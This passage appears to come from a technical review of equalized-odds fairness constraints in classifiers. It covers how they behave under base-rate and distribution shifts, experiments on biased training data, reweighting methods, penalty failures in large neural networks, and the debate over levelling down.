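The equalized-odds rule was 1.2 points less accurate than the most accurate rule at training, but it is 3.8 points more accurate after the swap. Among 2,000 people, it still makes 295 mistakes, while the other rule's mistakes rise from 271 to 371. That other rule has a high threshold for group B and misses 38% of the positives there, and B has many more positives now that they make up half the group.

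The second rule's accuracy stays the same because, when the error rates are equal across groups,

error = p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR,

where p is now the overall base rate. The swap leaves that at 0.35. If B's base rate rose to 0.5 and A's stayed at 0.5, the overall base rate would be 0.5, and the accuracy of the equalized-odds rule would fall to 0.830. That is still better than the other rule's 0.815.

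Even a partial swap of the base rates can make the equalized-odds rule the more accurate one. With the overall base rate held at 0.35, this happens once B's base rate exceeds about 0.27. But if the base rates move apart, to 0.6 in A and 0.1 in B, the rule's disadvantage grows from 1.2 points to 2.9. Whether the constraint later improves accuracy therefore depends on the direction of the change, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

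A hospital that knows the new base rates can instead correct its predicted probabilities. Asiaee and Aryan restate a standard correction, which multiplies each person's odds by their group's new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. In B, an old probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8. This correction would bring the unconstrained model's accuracy back to 0.865, more than equalized odds allows, but the TPR gap would still be 0.22, now in B's favour. Equalized odds therefore helps most when nobody notices the change or corrects for it.

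### Equalized odds as a form of stability

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove the general version of this result. If the distribution of scores for each label is the same in every group, the expected loss stays constant when base rates change within groups but the overall base rate does not. The proof splits the loss into one average for each combination of group and label. The averages for a given label are equal across groups, so the loss doesn't depend on how people with that label are divided between the groups. Makar and D'Amour also prove, under further assumptions about how the features arise, that the best predictor with constant loss satisfies equalized odds.

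Makar and D'Amour use the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. If pneumonia is more common among men in the training data, a network can improve its predictions by detecting signs of sex in the image. At a hospital where the pattern is reversed, using those signs makes its predictions worse. Training for equalized odds discourages the network from using them, which lowers performance on the original data but helps preserve it where the pattern differs. They therefore argue that a developer who cares only about performance may still have a reason to want equalized odds.

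Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, published in September, turn the relationship into a definition. They keep P(X | Y, A) and the overall base rate fixed and vary the group composition within each label. If π is the share of positives who belong to group A, the TPR over both groups together is

overall TPR = TPR_B + π × (TPR_A − TPR_B).

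The overall TPR is a straight line in π, one group's share of the positives, and its slope is the TPR difference between the groups. The overall FPR is likewise a straight line in that group's share of the negatives. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if and only if both lines are flat. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two slopes in absolute value, so it measures how sensitive the overall error rates are to changes in the group makeup of the positives and negatives.

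In the swapped example, A's share of all positives falls from 71% to 29%. Because the rule that was most accurate before the swap has a TPR 0.22 higher for A, its overall TPR drops from 0.778 to 0.684. A's share of negatives rises from 38% to 62%, which raises the overall FPR from 0.089 to 0.115. These two changes account for the entire five-point fall in accuracy.

Taturyan and colleagues also propose a training method that fits classifiers to data reweighted to many group compositions, then mixes the classifiers so that the overall rate stays near a chosen level for all those compositions. Their experiments cover demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

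### When the guarantee fails

The theorem no longer applies if the new positives differ from the old ones. Suppose B's base rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because of milder cases, whose scores average 0.5 instead of 1. At the shared threshold of 0.31, the model classifies 76% of the original cases as positive but only 58% of the milder ones. B's TPR falls to 0.65, 11 percentage points below A's.

Medical researchers call such variation in a test's performance the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, one in three of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity (the TPR) or specificity (one minus the FPR). In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. At the upper end of that range, a ten-point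 rise in prevalence in one group alone would create an FPR gap of about five points.

The mix of cases can also change without anyone's illness becoming milder. If a disease spreads only among younger women, women with the disease are younger on average than before, so P(X | Y, A) changes for women. When a hospital starts testing patients without symptoms, many of its recorded cases no longer look like those in the training data. If doctors lower the cut-off for a diagnosis, borderline negatives become positives. The TPR then usually falls because the new positives have low scores, and the FPR falls because the highest-scoring negatives are now counted as positives.

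The effect of a change in base rates depends largely on whether the outcome causes the features or the features cause the outcome. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, so the shadows plausibly look the same however common pneumonia is. Makar and D'Amour contrast this with predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors, which are among its causes. If exposure to those factors rises, the base rate rises too, but P(Y | X, A) stays fixed. This is called covariate shift, and it can change both error rates.

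For example, suppose 20% of a group has high exposure and a 60% risk of disease, the rest have a 10% risk, and the classifier labels only those with high exposure positive. The base rate is 20%, the TPR 60% and the FPR 10%. If the share with high exposure grows to half the group, the base rate rises to 35%, the TPR to 86% and the FPR to 31%. If only one of two initially identical groups changed this way, the equalized-odds gap would rise from zero to 26 points.

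The guarantee also no longer holds if the new site resets the thresholds, which it may have good reason to do. At the same TPR, the rule with equalized odds misses 49 cases per 1,000 people in B when the base rate is 0.2 and 122 when it is 0.5. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, recommends evaluating tests and their thresholds for each setting's prevalence.

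In the normal example, any threshold shared by the groups would preserve equalized odds. If a model's developers did not match whole score distributions across groups, its error rates may be equal only at the original threshold.

Resetting each group's threshold separately is even riskier. When Asiaee and Aryan did this to restore equal acceptance rates in their synthetic data, the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.03 to about 0.15.

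Retraining ends the guarantee altogether, since it produces a different classifier, even if the developer keeps the same method and the same λ.

### How far the gap can grow

When P(X | Y, A) changes, a developer may still be able to limit the damage on paper. Chen and colleagues assume that each group's data can shift by at most a known amount and calculate the worst result. Their general bound is

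new gap ≤ old gap + Σ L_g × B_g,

where the sum runs over the groups. B_g is the largest possible shift in group g, on whatever scale the developer chooses, and L_g is the most that the worst-case gap can grow per unit of that shift. The bound applies to several fairness criteria, but the developer must find a suitable L_g for each.

For two groups' acceptance rates under prevalence shift, B_g is the change in group g's base rate and L_g is the absolute difference between its TPR and FPR. Under the equalized-odds rule in the normal example, acceptance rates differ by 0.198 at training. If each base rate can move by five points, the difference can grow to at most 0.264. It reaches that value if A's base rate rises and B's falls, but stays at 0.198 if both rise by five points. The bound ignores the direction of the changes, so it is often pessimistic. It also implies that a more informative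 classifier has less stable acceptance rates.

For equal opportunity under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues first bound each group's TPR and then take the largest difference possible within those bounds. If both TPRs could fall anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap could be as large as 0.10. Equalized odds also requires the same calculation for the FPR. Finding the bounds is the difficult part, and they derive them from the distance between the old and new feature distributions.

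A simpler bound follows from the same reasoning. Let d_A be the total variation distance between the old and new feature distributions of A's positives, and d_B the same for B. No group's TPR can change by more than its distance, so

new TPR gap ≤ old TPR gap + d_A + d_B.

In the example with milder cases, d_A is zero and d_B, calculated from the scores, is 0.118. The resulting gap was 0.108, which is close to the bound.

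Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in US census data, using income above $50,000 as the label and sex as the group. For models from 2014 reused in the same state in 2018, the acceptance-rate bound was larger than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the equal-opportunity bound also exceeded the actual change, but it was tighter for more accurate classifiers.

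Bounds like these are most useful before deployment. Measuring the shift among positives requires labelled cases from the new site, and a hospital with enough of those can measure the TPR gap directly. A hospital without them can still calculate how much shift it could tolerate. For example, a model with a TPR gap of 0.05 will stay within a limit of 0.10 as long as d_A and d_B add up to no more than 0.05.

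## Experiments in which researchers set the base rates

Researchers have also varied the base rates in training data, trained a new model for each setting and compared the results. When they simulate the data, they know every true label, so they can check whether a constraint that appears to lower accuracy really does.

### Recovering the best classifier from incomplete data

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that a fairness constraint can raise accuracy when the training data misrepresent one group. They assume two groups, A and B, each with its own best possible classifier. Both classifiers accept the same share of their group and misclassify the same share η, with the errors spread evenly, so the groups have equal base rates. Each of B's positives then stays in the training data with only probability β.

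Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200, and the best classifier accepts half of each group and is right 60% of the time. Of the 100 people it accepts in B, 60 are positive and 40 negative. If half of B's positives are missing from the training data, 30 positives and 40 negatives remain of those 100 people. An unconstrained model then makes fewer mistakes on the training data by rejecting them too, so it rejects everyone in B.

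Deleting positives at random doesn't change the best classifier's TPR or FPR, so it still satisfies equalized odds on the incomplete data. Under the constraint, a model can reject those 100 people in B only if it also rejects the matching 400 in A, of whom 240 are positive and 160 negative. Accepting both sets gains 80 correct labels in A and loses 10 in B, so constrained training returns the best classifier. In general, this works if

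(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is B's share of the population. The sound data on A have to outweigh the damaged data on B.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, using equal opportunity as the constraint. It assumes that the most accurate classifier is already fair, which is usually not the case when true base rates differ.

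### Moving the base rates apart

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how the theorem holds up with limited data and different base rates. Their software injects a known bias into the training data and evaluates the resulting model on unbiased data. They simulated people with three features, put 20% of them in the minority group and set η to 0.4, so even the best classifier is only 60% accurate. They then deleted varying shares of the minority's positives and trained a logistic regression for equalized odds, using the grid-search version of the reductions method. (They state the theorem's condition without its final η, which would make it true for every η below 0.5, but their settings satisfy the full condition as well.)

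With 300 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of deletion. Agreement rose to 94.2% with 3,000 examples and 98.2% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model was closer to the best classifier than the constrained model was whenever 20% or fewer of the minority group's positive examples had been deleted. A constraint has little to correct at low levels of deletion because, in this setup, an unconstrained model with unlimited data would depart from the best classifier only if more than a third of those examples were deleted.

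Akpinar and colleagues then moved the base rates apart by shifting the majority's features, with 30,000 training examples and 40% of the minority's positives deleted. The constrained model matched the best classifier when the base rates were equal and differed from it more as the base rates diverged. With base rates of 0.5 in the minority and 0.8 in the majority, the two agreed on only 42.3% of minority cases. Given the 40% noise, this implies that the constrained model's accuracy for the minority was about 48%, which is worse than random guessing.

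These "base rates" are the shares that the best classifier accepts before the noise is added. The shares of people with a positive true label are 0.50 and 0.56, so a difference of only six points caused this damage. The best classifier has a TPR of 0.60 in the minority and 0.86 in the majority, and FPRs of 0.40 and 0.73, so it violates equalized odds even if no data are missing.

The heavy noise makes this result more extreme than it would be in most applications. With 10% noise, the same shift would put the true base rates 24 points apart, but the best classifier's equalized-odds gap would be 0.21 instead of 0.33. Akpinar and colleagues warn that their simplified biases don't capture the biases in real data and that their results don't prove how a method will perform in practice.

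They repeated the experiments with threshold adjustment. It performed about as well as the grid search when the base rates were equal, but when they differed, it agreed with the best classifier less often than the grid search did on the minority group. But the grid search gave equal weight to error and unfairness, so it could leave part of the gap open, while threshold adjustment closed the gap completely on the training data. The grid search may have done better only because it enforced a weaker constraint. Testing this would require comparing the methods at the same remaining gap.

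Threshold adjustment also failed to run in some of the smallest simulations. With 300 training examples and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, it failed in 5 of 50 runs because the unadjusted model gave everyone in one group the same label.

### Why a measured cost can be wrong

Researchers normally use test data with the same kind of labels as the training data to measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy. If those labels are biased, the measured reduction can be far from the real one and can even have the wrong sign.

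This example again has 800 people in A and 200 in B. Nobody is missing, but half of B's positives are mislabeled as negative. The table shows the best model each kind of training could produce with unlimited data.

| | Accuracy against recorded labels | Accuracy against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| Equal opportunity | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Equalized odds | 56.3% | 57.3% |

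The unconstrained model rejects everyone in B, which improves its accuracy on the recorded labels. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier because the positives who kept their label are a random sample of all positives, so the TPR measured on them is correct. An analyst who had only the recorded labels would report that the constraint lowers accuracy by 4 points, when it actually raises accuracy by 2 points.

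Equalized odds does worse because the mislabelled positives count as negatives. On the recorded labels, the best classifier has an FPR of 0.47 in B and 0.40 in A. To equalize these rates, training makes the decisions in A worse, rejecting 13% of the people it should accept and accepting 20% of those it should reject. The constraint's true effect is to lower accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with the measured 6.7. Blum and Stangl likewise prove that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier from missing positives, mislabelled positives or both, within limits, and that equalized odds doesn't succeed under such broad conditions.

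Equalized odds can also preserve a disadvantage that biased labels created, because it allows acceptance rates to differ as much as the recorded base rates do. In one setting in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), the unadjusted model approved 72% of group A and 5.5% of group B. Adjusting for equalized odds changed these rates only to 69% and 6.4%, while adjusting for demographic parity changed them to 58% and 66%.

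In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, or flipped some or all of its positive labels, and left the test data unchanged. Removing people harmed fairness less than the literature had suggested. Flipping labels harmed it much more, especially when features revealed the group. The models had no fairness term, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a fairness constraint reduces predictive performance. Ceccon and colleagues also treated the original labels as correct, although the datasets include criminal records and they describe policing data as biased.

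In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) trained boosted trees on simulated credit data with a penalty for violating demographic parity. As they gradually increased the penalty weight, AUROC fell on test data with the same bias as the training data, but the same models' AUROC rose on data simulated without any effect of group membership.

Leininger and colleagues found the same pattern in 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. No unbiased version of these records exists, so they built one by transforming the records as if race had no effect on the outcome. This makes the two groups' approval rates roughly equal, which favours a model with equal acceptance rates. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the whole difference in approvals is unjust.

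A simulation cannot test that assumption, because whoever writes the simulation decides what the true labels are. In the example above, B's recorded base rate is 25% and A's is 50%. Half of B's positives may be mislabelled as negatives, or B's true base rate may be 25%, in which case the measured losses of 4.0 and 6.7 points are real. The recorded data would look the same in both cases, so deciding between them requires outside evidence, such as the studies Blum and Stangl cite of crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

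### Giving every group the same class balance

If the labels are sound, a developer can remove the difference in base rates from the training data by weighting the examples. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, give each person the weight

size of the person's group / number of people in that group with the same label.

Positives and negatives then have equal total weight within each group. In the first section's bank example, each experienced worker who repaid would get a weight of 3, and each who did not would get 1.5. Among young workers, the weights would be 10 for those who repaid and 1.11 for those who did not. Reweighting is a pre-processing method, but it acts through the training loss.

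Yu and colleagues prove that for a logistic regression whose errors average to zero within each group, these weights make the soft TPR and the soft FPR add up to 1 in every group. The rates can still differ between groups. For example, if the soft TPR and FPR are 0.8 and 0.2 in one group and 0.6 and 0.4 in another, both pairs add up to 1 but the soft gap is 0.2.

An older method, reweighing, gives every group the overall base rate instead of an even split. In the earlier normal example, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, FairBalance would lead a well-fitted model to a threshold of 0 in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds with an accuracy of 84.1%. Reweighing would lead to a threshold of 0.31, the best possible rule under equalized odds, with an accuracy of 85.2%. The unconstrained optimum was 86.5%, so FairBalance loses about twice as much accuracy as necessary. If the base rates are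 equal and the features are less predictive for one group, neither method changes the gap, because the groups already have the same class balance.

Yu and colleagues tested the methods with logistic regression on eight datasets. The table shows the median result across 30 random splits, in percentage points. Where a dataset has two protected attributes, the TPR gap is the largest difference between any two of the four combined groups.

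| Dataset | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, reweighing | Accuracy, FairBalance | TPR gap, unweighted | TPR gap, reweighing | TPR gap, FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85 | 84 | 81 | 19 | 17 | 8 |
| COMPAS | 67 | 67 | 66 | 23 | 11 | 7 |
| Heart disease | 83 | 84 | 83 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Bank marketing | 90 | 90 | 84 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| German credit | 76 | 75 | 72 | 25 | 12 | 21 |
| Credit card default | 81 | 81 | 69 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
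| Grades in Portuguese | 92 | 91 | 89 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Grades in mathematics | 91 | 91 | 91 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Reweighing narrowed the TPR gap on all eight datasets and never lowered accuracy by more than a point. FairBalance narrowed it further on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, but usually with a larger loss of accuracy. On the credit card data, FairBalance lowered accuracy by 12 points and made the TPR gap in the classifier's decisions four times as wide, even though the soft TPR gap, a surrogate for it, shrank from 8 points to 2.

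Yu and colleagues nonetheless recommend FairBalance because it did best on a measure that averages the TPR and FPR differences. Differences in opposite directions cancel in that measure, as they do in the AIF360 function described in the first section. Yu and colleagues also point out that AUROC hardly changed. On the credit card data it stayed at 0.72, so the weights barely affected the ranking, and the lost accuracy came from where the threshold fell. They compared FairBalance only with other pre-processing methods and did not test it against a penalty or the reductions method.

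### Whether the ranking of methods holds

In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared eight methods on text while varying the mix of labels and groups in the training data. Their main task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with writers grouped by dialect (Standard or African American English). They measured the gap between groups as the root mean square of the TPR differences for the two labels. The TPR for "sad" is one minus the FPR for "happy", so this measure covers both parts of equalized odds.

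In one series of experiments, half of all training tweets were happy, but researchers varied the share within each dialect, from 20% in the first and 80% in the second to 80% in the first and 20% in the second. The unconstrained model's accuracy and fairness varied greatly across these settings. Seven of the eight methods stayed stable and performed about equally well. The exception was a method that edits a trained model's internal representations.

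The methods began to perform differently once the overall share of happy tweets changed too. With 90% happy tweets, the most accurate methods were consistently reweighting and a penalty that pulls the loss for each combination of group and label towards the overall loss. Fairness remained stable for these two methods and for downsampling, which discards examples until the groups are balanced within each label. With the other methods, including two kinds of adversarial training, the remaining gaps between groups depended on how the dialects were distributed.

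Reweighting succeeded partly because the test set always contained equal numbers of all four combinations. The weights give the training data the same mix, while most other methods were trained on one base rate and tested on another. Han and colleagues' experiment therefore combines retraining with a shift in base rates between training and use. Reweighting's advantage might be smaller if the test data were skewed like the training data.

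The ranking of methods did change on a second task, predicting one of 28 occupations from an online biography, where the test set kept its natural proportions. Adversarial training left the smallest TPR gaps when Han and colleagues varied only the gender mix within each occupation. When they also varied how common each occupation was, the penalty on every combination of occupation and gender did best under skewed conditions. FairBatch, which changes how often training samples each combination, crashed at the two most extreme settings because some batches contained no examples of the smallest combination. Han and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting.

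Equal base rates alone did not remove the gap. With the same share of happy tweets in both dialects, every model, including the unconstrained one, had a gap of roughly 0.10 to 0.18. The unconstrained model was slightly fairer when the shares were 40% and 60% than when both were 50%. One would expect this if the text is a better indicator of mood for one group than for the other.

### Small groups and unstable results

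Differences between methods can also be due to chance. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) ran nine experiments, each with its own dataset and fairness criterion, and repeated them on 100 splits into training and test data. They compared three methods: reweighing, an equalized-odds correction applied after training, and a more general correction of the same kind. They did not include an in-processing method or use equalized odds itself as a criterion, although some of the criteria require one of the two error rates to be equal across groups.

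In almost every experiment, fairness on the test data improved in some splits and worsened in others. In four of the nine experiments, no method reached full fairness. Accuracy usually fell. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was typically about ten times that in accuracy, so comparing fairness gaps can require far more splits than comparing accuracy. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, a partial correction produced a fairer model on new data than a full correction.

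Agrawal and colleagues report that the ability to remove bias varies with the "base rate of the protected class", by which they mean the group's share of the population, not the share of its members who are positive. They prove that part of the variance in a combined measure of performance and fairness is inversely proportional to group size. The finding therefore concerns how much results vary, and doesn't show that fairness methods work less well on average when positives are rare.

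Agrawal and colleagues varied group size and the share of positives in 20,000 simulated records and measured the ratio between the groups' false positive rates (FPRs). The ratio became less stable as either became more imbalanced. Using a ratio adds to the instability when the rates are low. For example, if both groups have an FPR of 1% and one more false positive among 100 negatives raises one group's FPR to 2%, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, but the difference grows by only one percentage point.

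## Experiments with neural networks on images and text

Most of the models discussed so far were small enough to make some mistakes on their training data, but large neural networks can fit every training label. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups found that penalties for unequal error rates often stop working in such networks.

### Why the penalty can switch off

If a network scores every positive in its training data near 1 and every negative near 0, the soft TPR is near 1 and the soft FPR near 0 in every group. The penalty on error rates is then near zero, and raising λ has little effect. The same network may still make far more mistakes on new people from one group than on new people from another. This is probably why Boubekraoui and colleagues' boosted trees failed on the obesity data.

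A demographic parity penalty, by contrast, does not fall to zero when a network fits every label and base rates differ. The network accepts each group at its base rate, so acceptance rates still differ and the penalty continues to favor reducing that difference.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) split a group's error on new data into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from labels that no model could predict, bias from a model too simple to fit the pattern, and variance from which examples happened to be in the training set. Noise and bias also cause errors on the training data, so a small model's training errors give a reasonable estimate of the gap between groups on new data. In a large image classifier, noise and bias are both close to zero, so the gap on new images is roughly the difference between the groups' variances, which can't be measured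 from the training data.

Variance usually falls as the number of examples grows, so it affects rare combinations of group and label most. The CelebA training set, for instance, has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

### MinDiff in narrow and wide networks

In 2022, Veldanda and colleagues tested this by training networks of many widths with MinDiff, which they applied to actual positives to target equal opportunity. They set λ to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and repeated each run ten times.

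The first dataset, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The background defines the group. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on between 10 and 10,000 random combinations of the outputs of a fixed, pre-trained network. With about 400 combinations or more, it fitted every training label. With fewer, a larger λ cut the TPR gap substantially with a small loss of accuracy. In the models that fitted every label, a larger λ changed neither the gap nor the accuracy.

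On CelebA, whole networks were trained to recognise blond hair, with 1 to 64 channels in the first block. Networks with 11 or more channels fitted every training label. The table shows test results in percentage points.

| Channels | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 1.5 | TPR gap, λ = 0 | TPR gap, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 19 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 44.0 | 41.3 |
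| 64 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty clearly helped only the narrowest networks, and even at five channels it left a gap of 37 points. Its effect had already faded at nine channels, where the networks still couldn't fit all the training data. In a wide network, the training loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps and stayed there.

Veldanda and colleagues then used weight decay, early stopping and flooding to try to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Early stopping ends training once the loss on separate validation data starts to rise. Flooding replaces the ordinary loss L with |L − b| + b, so training raises L whenever it falls below the chosen level b. To compare the results, they set separate thresholds for men and women that held the TPR gap to 10 points, and measured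 the resulting error.

| Error (%) with the TPR gap held to 10 points | 5 channels | 19 channels | 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff and weight decay (0.001) | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff and flooding (b = 0.1) | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

With flooding or early stopping, the widest network became the best. But in the first two rows, threshold adjustment on an unpenalised network did at least as well as MinDiff followed by threshold adjustment. It is also unclear how much of the later improvement came from the penalty, because the comparison doesn't include a network with flooding and no penalty. The widest network with flooding made fewer errors under the fairness limit than the unpenalised one made with no limit (4.67% against 4.99%), which suggests that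 flooding improved the network in general.

No single remedy worked best in every case. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked best, and flooding helped little. Smaller batches helped only when networks were close to the width at which they began to fit every training label.

### Gaps that close in training and reopen elsewhere

A year earlier, *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reported similar failures in face recognition and in reading chest X-rays. For the X-rays, it measured the difference in AUROC between men and women, averaged over five conditions. An equalized-odds penalty left this difference at 0.002 on the training images but raised it from 0.047 to 0.087 on the test images. The test set had only 234 images, too few to support the paper's conclusion that such penalties can make a model less fair. On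 about 45,000 validation images, the difference was 0.007 with or without the penalty, and AUROC was about 0.01 lower with it. The penalty therefore more likely left fairness unchanged than reduced it.

Another penalty, on the difference between men's and women's average loss, did narrow the gap on the test images. For one condition, the AUROC difference between the sexes fell from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, where a flexible network can satisfy a constraint on one attribute by shifting its errors to groups defined by another. This case is weak evidence because dividing 234 images by age leaves very few in each group.

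Their face-recognition results are based on more data. The network was less accurate for women, so they trained it to separate women's faces by a wider margin. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. On 1,000 people the network had never seen, the gap grew from 4.2 points to 8.1, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. On a separate dataset, the same training lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 for Indian faces.

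Cherepanova and colleagues tried computing the penalty on held-out validation images instead of the training images, but the gap on the test images still didn't shrink. They think the network overfitted the validation images too.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in response to these results. It trains a network normally, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer with a fairness penalty. The last layer alone has too few parameters to fit every label, so errors remain for the penalty to act on.

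The method depends on the frozen layers having learned the right features, and Mao and colleagues checked this on CelebA. The ordinary network's accuracy was 27% for the combination of gender and hair colour on which it did worst. They then isolated the hair in the photographs, retrained the last layer on 428 of the hair-only images and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the worst combination was 86%. The frozen layers had evidently learned features that identify blond hair, but the original last layer used them poorly.

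The main results are averages over 20 runs. The balanced data contain 1,569 images of each combination of gender and hair colour.

| | Equalized-odds gap, training | Equalized-odds gap, test | Weighted accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4 |
| Last layer, no penalty | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3 |
| Last layer, balanced data, no penalty | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8 |
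| Last layer, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2 |

The full method cut the gap by 39 points and lowered accuracy by about two points. Retraining the last layer on balanced data, without any fairness term, cut the gap by 29 points. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each gap is uncertain by several points. On a second task, classifying whether a person is over 35 from their face, the method reduced the gap from 14.1 to 2.6 points and accuracy from 80.4% to 78.1%.

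Differing base rates may explain part of the benefit of balancing. Mao and colleagues and Cherepanova and colleagues both print a penalty formula that divides a group's false negatives by the size of the whole group instead of by its number of positives. The penalty therefore compares the groups' false negative rates multiplied by their base rates. In CelebA's validation data, about 25% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so this part of the penalty is almost zero for a model that misses 4% of blond women and 48% of blond men. In the balanced data, both base rates are 50%, so this part of the penalty is proportional to the difference in false negative rates, as it should be. Zafar and colleagues' covariance has the same flaw, and dividing by the number of positives fixes both.

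### Wider margins for rare combinations

Deng and colleagues kept the whole network trainable and used the wider margins described earlier. Their reasoning starts from a bound on how much worse a perfectly fitted model can do on new data. For each combination of group and label, the bound is proportional to

1 / (margin × √number of examples).

A wider margin can compensate for having few examples of a combination of group and label. With two labels and no distinction between groups, the best margin for each label is inversely proportional to the fourth root of its number of examples. CelebA's training set has 5.7 times as many people without blond hair as with it, so the margin for blond people should be about 1.5 times as wide as the margin for everyone else. Deng and colleagues add terms that widen the margin further for a group with few examples of a label.

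Most of the improvement came from a simpler version of the method, which based margins on the label alone, without regard to gender. At the strictest tolerance, it reduced the violation on CelebA's test images from 20.3% to 5.4%, compared with 2.8% for the full method. At the loosest, it reduced the violation from 26.2% to 3.0%, compared with 2.7%. As with last-layer retraining, then, much of the gap came from the network's poor handling of a rare label, and correcting for rarity did more than the fairness term.

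### Levelling down in image classifiers

When a penalty does narrow the gap in a large network, it may do so by levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested several kinds of fairness methods on 13 CelebA labels, with gender as the group. The methods included oversampling, an adversary, penalties and synthetic training images. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women, and all but one lowered the TPR. The gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more.

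Their explanation is that none of these methods used errors on held-out data, so none could identify which group's predictions needed improving. But a method can always narrow the gap between groups by making the classifier worse, since a random or constant classifier has no gap. If a study reports only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, this will look like an ordinary trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

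Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, and propose a training method to raise that accuracy. The method identifies the group on held-out data and creates new training images for it by blending similar faces. Its effect on the gaps between groups depended on how they defined the groups. With men and women as the two groups and 10,000 training images, accuracy in the worse group rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the TPR gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. With four groups, one for each combination of gender and label, and 160,000 images, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the TPR gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

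Base rates explain the difference. When a label is rare in a group, as blond hair is among men, the group's accuracy depends little on its TPR. Its accuracy also changes when the label's prevalence shifts, even if its error rates don't. Developers who want a worst-group measure that such a shift doesn't affect can therefore use the worst TPR and the worst FPR separately.

### The moral objection and minimum rates

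Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is rarely justifiable. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could first relabel some borderline Black patients as high risk. This would find more cancers but cause more false alarms, which is reasonable because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. If a gap remained, the hospital could then relabel some borderline white patients as low risk until the two TPRs matched. This second step levels down, because it delays treatment for some white patients and helps no Black patient.

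Ordinary fairness methods raise the worse-served group's rate and lower the other group's because they look for the most accurate classifier with equal rates. Changing predictions for borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-served group's rate would mean also changing predictions in which the classifier is more confident. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which applies exponentiated gradient to the Adult dataset, with deeper decision trees. Equalizing the true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men.

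Because women gained, this result is a trade-off rather than levelling down in the strict sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to the men's loss because the women's gain didn't require it. Their objection is persuasive for diagnosis, since one patient can receive a diagnosis without taking it from another, but it is weaker when places are limited. If a clinic can scan only 100 people, scanning more people in one group to find more patients means scanning fewer in the other.

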